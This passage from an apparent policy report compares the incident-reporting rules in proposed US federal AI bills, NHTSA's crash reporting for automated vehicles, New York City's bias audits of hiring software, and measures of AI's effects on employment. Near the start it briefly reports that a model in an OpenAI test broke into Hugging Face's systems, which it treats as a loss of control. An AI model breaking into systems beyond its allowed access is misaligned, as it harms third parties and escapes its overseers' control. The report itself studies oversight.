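Timing would have been a problem even under a broader law. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. California's 15-day reporting period would have started only when OpenAI made that connection. California also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim can file a report, whereas none of the EU AI Office's three channels quite fits a victim. But a report from Hugging Face would have been subject to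 the same narrow definition, and the company did not yet know whose model was involved.

According to the commentator Goryachev, OpenAI later cited the incident when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It called its approach "reverse federalism", with states acting where Congress has not. Litigation may reveal more than the reporting law did. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer fraud law, in which the plaintiffs can seek internal documents.

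### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. The bills differ more in what officials would learn about a model once it is in use.

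| Proposal | What officials could see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Incident reports, risks from internal use, audit reports and urgent warnings from outside assessors | Suspend or restrict a model for limited periods and seek daily fines |
| MONITOR Act | Assessments by independent verification organisations | Decide whether a model may be released, and block dangerous ones |
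| SAFE AI Act draft | Incident reports and whatever government evaluators learn inside the companies | Halt a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, enforce safety standards and seek civil penalties |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for a danger that appears after release. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version. Each of the largest developers must retain a licensed outside assessor, who can see unredacted records at any time. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, followed by a final order for up to 90. The secretary can renew the final order only with new findings. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the secretary must justify the order. Breaking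 an order could cost $10 million a day per violation.

That procedure would also limit the government, because no federal body could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. The bill defines such a risk by the same scale of harm as California does. A narrow jailbreak like the one in June might not meet that threshold, though the Commerce Department could perhaps still invoke export controls on other grounds. The bill's reporting requirements go further than those in SB 53. Its summary lists any loss of control as a critical safety incident, without mentioning death or injury, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

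The MONITOR Act would require officials to license an advanced model before its release, which Hashim and colleagues consider a formal version of what the Trump administration already does in practice. This would give the government its greatest influence before anyone uses the model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the Act's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), also praised the idea of more continuous oversight, in which independent monitors inside AI companies would evaluate and report risks.

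Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use. These evaluators might have known about a test like OpenAI's while it was going on. The draft would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without waiting for an official to act. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

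None of the three is likely to help the older job applicants in the earlier example, because all three are aimed at catastrophic dangers from the most advanced models rather than harms such as a skewed shortlist. The July FRONTIER Act explicitly leaves laws on the use of AI, such as those on hiring, to the states.

All three proposals are still far from becoming law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported her version. Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, and one of its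 three sponsors is a Republican.

Congress has been slow with smaller measures too. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Duball wrote at the end of that month that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

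### Who writes the rules

Critics of these plans worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests, for example by obtaining weak rules. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. Data & Society had raised a similar concern about a White House working group that reportedly included only officials and companies, with no independent researchers, labour representatives or state regulators.

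Another concern is that large companies will welcome strict rules that small rivals cannot afford. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds address this fairly well, because only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a permanent outside assessor.

Ensuring that the assessors are independent is harder, because the developer would choose and presumably pay them. The bill's safeguards are licensing, a ban on misleading opinions and a yearly study of the assessors' independence by Congress's audit office. The SAFE AI Act avoids this conflict of interest by using government employees, but the government would have to recruit enough of them, which the EU AI Office has struggled to do.

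The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act mainly argued that uniform national standards should replace conflicting state rules. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. State attorneys general could still have chosen to receive the federal reports. An earlier draft would have overridden certain state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

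Reporting incidents to several states seems to be a modest burden, since a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline can send much the same document to California. Audits would be a greater burden if each state required its own. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, which concerns decisions about people rather than catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

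Support for overriding state AI laws has fallen in Congress, among Republicans as well as Democrats. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called the idea a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner. By December, none of the three proposals would displace stronger state laws. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

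## US crash reporting for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order. This requirement began years before any US state required reports about advanced AI models.

The Order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving under at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must stay alert throughout. Millions of privately owned cars have Level 2 systems.

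### Which crashes companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), binds only the companies it names. They numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and included carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia. The Order applies to prototypes on public roads as well as finished products, so NHTSA avoids the question of whether the law covers a product still in testing, a question that complicates the EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

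Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A company cannot escape the duty because the driver grabbed the wheel, or the system switched itself off, just before impact. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was, and NHTSA relaxed several of the rules in June 2025:

| Crash | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
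| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is involved | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days, and only if a vehicle struck that person |
| An air bag inflates | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving, no report for Level 2 |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | The following month | The following month, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something |

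NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while NHTSA's follow-up often began several days later. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly about the most notable crashes. NHTSA expects the changes to cut paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. However, anyone comparing crash counts from before and after June 2025 has to allow for the new thresholds.

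The deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the claim. Under the EU AI Act, a provider instead reports a serious incident once it has found at least a likely link between its system and the harm. NHTSA's approach leaves companies less room to argue, because they must report before officials consider the cause. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

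The Order expires three years after its issue in April 2025, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, which it aims to update monthly. Each report names the company and the vehicle model, and describes the crash and its circumstances. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The exception for written accounts matters most. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found redactions in nearly all the accounts they read, and some companies had blacked out the whole text. NHTSA's system is still far more open than California's system for advanced AI models, which keeps individual reports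 from the public.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), the source of the latest total from NHTSA analysts, counts 1,493 separate crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. Cars and other light vehicles accounted for 1,437 of them, including 495 in 2024 and 434 in the first half of 2025. In about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle was standing still. By the summer of 2026, Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an independent tracker, had matched 2,686 reports to the fleets it follows, though two companies may report the same crash.

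For planning purposes, NHTSA estimates that companies will report 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. The Level 2 estimate is in line with the number of reports the agency has received since the change.

The Level 2 figures are less complete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker may never learn of a crash in a private car unless the owner reports it, and that the owner may not mention that the system was on. Other carmakers receive data from the vehicle almost immediately, so a company with better data collection can appear to have more dangerous cars.

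### From report to recall

NHTSA officials screen incoming reports for crashes that deserve a closer look and for patterns across crashes. They can then inspect the vehicle and the site, or send the company a mandatory request for information. If they suspect a safety defect, they open a formal investigation, which may end in a recall. Companies often carry out recalls of automated vehicles by updating the software.

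On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride, a developer of self-driving cars. This is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency had identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles' paths, failed to slow for stopped vehicles and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA thought this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

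On 20 August NHTSA received a recall notice from Avride covering 223 vehicles, because software before a certain version might change lanes or merge without keeping a safe distance. Avride was to update the whole fleet by the end of the month. Avride is on the Order's list and has to report when one of its cars hits another vehicle or an object, so most of the 16 crashes probably reached NHTSA that way. Only one crash had involved an injury, a minor one, so the regulator obtained a correction before anyone was badly hurt, as an early-warning system should.

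In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the agency was investigating the driver assistance system after five crashes into stopped vehicles, in which three people died and eleven others were injured. Comma.ai is also on the Order's list, but its software runs in customers' own cars, so the company is less likely to hear of a crash promptly.

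The Order defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies need not report harms that occur without one. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, for example, may delay a patient's care by several minutes. In July the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA can still investigate such cases when it hears of them through complaints or the press. In May it declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to companies' workload.

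### What Cruise left out

The Order also depends on companies reporting crashes in full. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first written reports to NHTSA left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned what happened next from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company halted driverless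 operations nationwide that week. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

In 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission imposed a $112,500 penalty on Cruise. The company also agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to accept closer supervision for at least two years. It admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. These sums were small for a company owned by General Motors. Losing its permits and the public's trust did much more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

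Cruise was subject to the old one-day rule, but the short deadline did not help in this case. Officials needed evidence from outside the report. Some commenters on the Order in 2026 asked for independent verification of companies' reports, but NHTSA replied that this would delay reporting. It prefers to compare the reports with police reports, news coverage and complaints. This is reasonable for crashes on city streets, which usually have witnesses, but would work poorly for an AI system whose failures only its developer can see.

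### Twenty crashes, but over how many miles?

A list of crash reports makes two fleets look equally safe if each reports 20 crashes in a year, even if one has driven 1 million miles and the other 20 million. The first fleet has had 20 crashes per million miles and the second only one. If the second fleet drives 40 million miles the next year and reports 30 crashes, its crash total rises by half even though its rate per mile falls by a quarter.

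Neither the Order nor any other national rule requires companies to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. California has long made companies report the miles they drive under its testing permits, but these figures are of little use for judging commercial services in other states. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, which it puts at 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its competitors publish little or nothing. When Avride responded to the investigation by saying that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, outsiders had no good way to check the claim.

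In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require each fleet to report its monthly mileage by location. NHTSA refused in May, saying that the Order is meant to find defects, not compare companies, and that it can demand mileage during an investigation. This is partly convincing, because officials don't need a crash rate to see that a car repeatedly steers into nearby vehicles. But mileage would also help them decide which fleet to investigate first, and under the present rules they may get it only after they have decided.

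### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Crashes per mile are not a fair comparison between automated vehicles and human drivers, because companies must report bumps that most drivers would never mention to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) devoted most of their work to correcting for this. They began with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 on vehicles that can drive without a person. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

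They read the company's account of each of these crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, or 22%. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%.

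The result depends on excluding minor crashes. Before Teoh and colleagues removed them, their sample contained 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, or about 7.4 per million miles. That uncorrected rate would have made Waymo appear nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Police had been involved in 68% of the crashes they rated as reportable and 16% of the rest, which suggests that the ratings were sensible. Waymo's advantage over people was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than people, based on two crashes.

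Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent than those of human drivers, but this somewhat overstates Waymo's safety advantage, because nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo may also have driven more on slow streets. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this, because mileage by speed limit was not available for Waymo or for human drivers.

Waymo's own comparison is more recent and covers over five times the distance. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) suggests the true gap is wider, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. However, in earlier studies Waymo's researchers added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures. If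 they did so again, Carscoops' adjustment would count those crashes twice. Outsiders can check Waymo's crashes against NHTSA's files, but they have to rely on the company's mileage figures.

None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate a crash rate for companies that don't publish their mileage, and those companies may well have worse safety records. The method will also become impractical as fleets grow, because researchers have to read every crash account.

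### Why a crash is easier to monitor than a chatbot's mistake

A crash is visible because it leaves a dented car, and often a witness or an injured person with a reason to complain. It happens at a known time and place, so investigators can find out which software was running. It also involves a vehicle with an identification number and, usually, one company responsible for the driving. NHTSA could therefore trace Avride's fault to certain software versions in 223 cars.

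General-purpose models have few of these advantages, because their mistakes often go unnoticed and several companies may share responsibility for them. Reporting is already weaker for Level 2 driving systems because companies sell them to the public and no longer monitor them. Regulators of chatbots would also have to decide what to count instead of miles, since conversations range from a request for a recipe to an hour of medical advice.

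## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor compare the results by sex and race every year, and to publish the comparison. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

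### Which tools and which employers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank, classify or recommend people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. Broadly, the job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law does not cover software that searches a CV database or invites people to apply, even though such software affects who applies.

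The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DCWP's rules limit that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. For example, an employer that combines a software score with an interview rating needs an audit if the score counts for 60% of the decision, but not if it counts for 50%.

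These duties fall on employers and employment agencies, whereas the EU AI Act puts most of the burden on the firm that makes the tool. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software developers based elsewhere. A vendor may commission one audit for all its customers, but each employer must ensure that the latest audit is less than a year old. New York's law does cover ordinary private employers, most of which will not have to carry out the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment.

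The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But DCWP does not license or approve auditors. A public commenter on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) warned that unregulated auditors could favour large clients.

Employers must post a summary of the audit in the careers section of their website, with the source of the data, the results for each group and the date they started using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will assess them and which qualifications or characteristics it will consider. Applicants can find out what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them, on the website or by asking in writing.

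The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. The hospital group NYU Langone Health objected to the ten-day wait, saying it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and urgently needed nurses. The final rules largely avoid this delay, because a general notice on the careers page also covers vacancies the employer advertises later.

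### How to calculate the impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for interviews. The selection rates are 60% and 40%. Men have the higher rate, so their ratio is 1, and the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women or Asian men.

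Some tools score applicants but do not select any. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can miss a good deal of bias, because employers with many applicants interview far fewer than half of them. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all 20 are men. Karvonen and Marks found their hiring gaps when they told models to accept only the top 10%.

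Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio for employers to reach. DCWP says in its guidance that the law "does not require any specific actions" after an audit. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful difference. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not by itself prove or rule out discrimination. Illinois's human rights law is more direct. Since January 2026 it has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

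### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not measure validity, meaning whether the tool picks people who would do the job well. Software that chose applicants by lottery would get ratios close to 1 if enough people applied. In practice, some audits have used randomly generated scores for fake applicants, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), which analysed all 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The rules allow test data when an employer has too few real results, but they do not specify what test data must look like.

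Many applicants decline to give demographic information. Auditors must leave these people out of the calculation, and DCWP does not let them guess an applicant's race or sex. Suppose that another 50 women in the earlier example had not stated their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 of 150 and the ratio 0.44. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90 of 150 and the ratio 1. The published ratio would be 0.67 in both cases.

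In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. They calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If those applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8, which is still high for audits that vendors cite as proof of fairness.

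Small groups make the ratio unstable. If a tool selects 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but selecting two more women would raise it to 1. One of the city's own sample audits gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33 based on 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless numbers, but in practice it mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the results.

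Several employers may also pool their data in one audit. Pooling gives the auditor larger groups and is a good way to find faults in the tool that affect many firms at once. A pooled audit is less useful to someone applying to one of those firms, because each firm may set its own cut-off score. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website.

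The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not help the older applicants in the earlier example. An employer can also rely on an audit for a year, even if the vendor replaces the underlying model the next day. The lack of version numbers made it hard for Gerchick and colleagues to compare one year's results with the next.

Employers do not have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, either. Another commenter on DCWP's rules argued that a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds is probably biased too, and leaves no record of the reasons for a decision. The criticism is fair, because an applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 may prefer to have a person decide without knowing whether that person would be any less biased.

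### The search of 391 employers' websites

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits and notices. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list of mainly companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, and trained 155 students to search for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what they had missed.

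The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students typically clicked through more than 15 pages of a website, often without success. They did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also provides little evidence about employers that mainly hire people without degrees.

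The 95% of employers with no published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have given its scores too little weight to need an audit. Only the employer knows how much weight it gives a score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an audit is missing and outsiders cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

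Employers also have a financial reason to decide that they are exempt. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a company to risk the fine.

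This may explain why the early published results looked so good. Of the 386 ratios Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. In the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure is not directly comparable with the nine in 386, since a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and a low one for a small group may be due to chance. Neither collection can show how biased hiring software in New York is overall, because employers decided which audits the researchers could see.

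### Waiting for complaints

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Its guidance asks people who complain to name the tool, describe any notice they received and explain what they think the employer did wrong. But applicants usually learn about a tool from the notice, so employers that ignore the law entirely are the least likely to attract complaints. Someone who suspects discrimination, and not just a missing audit or notice, has to go to the city's Commission on Human Rights instead. By contrast, carmakers must report crashes to NHTSA whether or not anyone complains.

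When Wright and colleagues published their study in 2024, they knew of no complaints to DCWP under the law. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" after examining DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

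DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped with the technical questions.

The 17 violations are only potential, and one company may account for several, so they do not show that half of the companies broke the law. But the gap between 1 and 17 is convincing evidence that the department's checks were poor, because both reviews covered the same companies. It is also consistent with what Gerchick and colleagues found in published audits. In 86% of the audits, they could not find the date when the employer started using the tool, which the law requires. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula.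 An official could have found either problem using a checklist, without any special powers.

Neither review seems to have dealt with employers that published nothing. To find out whether those employers are exempt, officials would have to see how they make hiring decisions. Wright and colleagues note that Local Law 144 itself gives DCWP no power to demand this information. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) points out that the department's commissioner does have a general power to issue subpoenas, but discusses it mainly in connection with consumer protection.

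### The city's answer and the changes of 2026

DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper lists four commitments: to send complaints about hiring tools to the right place, train staff across the department to handle them, write down its procedures, and interview companies or ask for demonstrations of their tools "where appropriate". The last is the most promising because a demonstration could show how much a recruiter depends on a tool's score. How useful it is will depend on whether DCWP makes the same requests of employers that claim to be exempt.

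After the audit, Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine as the department's commissioner. Levine had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. According to WilmerHale, DCWP now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and its priorities include algorithmic decisions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in the autumn Levine presented a city AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. Investigators must still divide their time between hiring software and other issues, including hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

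New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees but does not tighten the audits. Gerchick and colleagues had suggested the more practical change of requiring employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, DCWP, which would publish them in one place. DCWP could then see at once whose audit was out of date, and employers could no longer quietly replace an unfavourable audit with a better one at the same web address, as the law now allows. But the register would list only employers that accept that the law applies to them. To reach the rest, the city would have to narrow the exemption, for example by requiring an audit whenever a score plays any part in rejecting an applicant.

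## How governments measure AI's effects on employment

Governments measure AI's effects on employment using surveys of firms, layoff notices, payroll and tax records, and figures that AI companies publish about the use of their products. No single company could report the overall effect. Suppose an insurer replaces 20 claims clerks with an AI system. A slower rival loses customers and lays off 30 people, a software firm hires 10 engineers, and most of the clerks find other work within a year. The insurer can truthfully report 20 lost jobs, but its report would omit these other changes. Stein and colleagues wanted governments to collect statistics on such wider effects as part of monitoring, while Rao and colleagues left them out.

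### Asking firms whether they use AI

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which produces new figures every two weeks. The sample contains about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. TechInformed, citing a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the rate at just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

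Measured rates of AI use among firms depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job adverts could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. Plotting the two series as one line would make the change in wording look like a boom in adoption.

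Counting firms also gives small and large employers equal weight. Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 employees each and one insurer with 910. If only the insurer uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but that firm employs 91% of the workers. Nationally, 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and they accounted for 32% of employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

Workers report more AI use than firms do, probably in part because managers cannot see employees' personal chatbot accounts. In a separate survey of individuals in November 2025, about 41% said they used generative AI for work (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

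The survey tracks the spread of AI well and predicts it fairly well. Early in 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and the actual share in June was close to that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). But a firm that reports using AI may have anything from one employee drafting emails with it to an automated claims department. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries.

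### Asking employers why they cut jobs

American employers must usually warn the authorities before a mass layoff. New York's law covers companies with 50 or more employees, while the federal threshold is 100, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. In March 2025 New York became the first state to add a question about AI to its notice form. Employers must tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and name the technology.

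A little over a year after New York added a checkbox for AI-related layoffs to its WARN notices, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked it, the National Law Review reported. AI may not have contributed to any of those layoffs, but employers also have reasons to leave the box empty. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a human resources software company, said there is "real reputational risk" in blaming AI for a layoff (Onwards HR, *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI*, 2025). The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026).

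Companies talk about AI freely outside the official forms. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. These national figures are not directly comparable with New York's, but it is hard to reconcile a fifth of announced cuts nationally with no mention of AI in New York's notices. Companies may look efficient when they tell investors about AI, an incentive they don't have when filling in a form for the labour department.

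### What a company means when it names AI

Suppose a company cuts 100 customer service jobs and says that AI is the reason. At least three quite different things could have happened:

| What happened | What AI did | What an investigator would probably find |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot now answers most customers' questions | Replaced the workers | As many questions as before, with the chatbot's logs showing who handles them |
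| The company needed money for AI products and data centres | Took their budget but did none of their work | Higher spending on AI, and longer queues or busier colleagues |
| Sales fell, or the company had hired too many people | Nothing, but it made a better explanation | Lower revenue and little AI in the affected department |

Job cuts can also have several causes at once. A company cutting 100 jobs might automate 30, cut 50 because sales are down and cut 20 to pay for software. A ticked box or a line in a press release can't show that breakdown.

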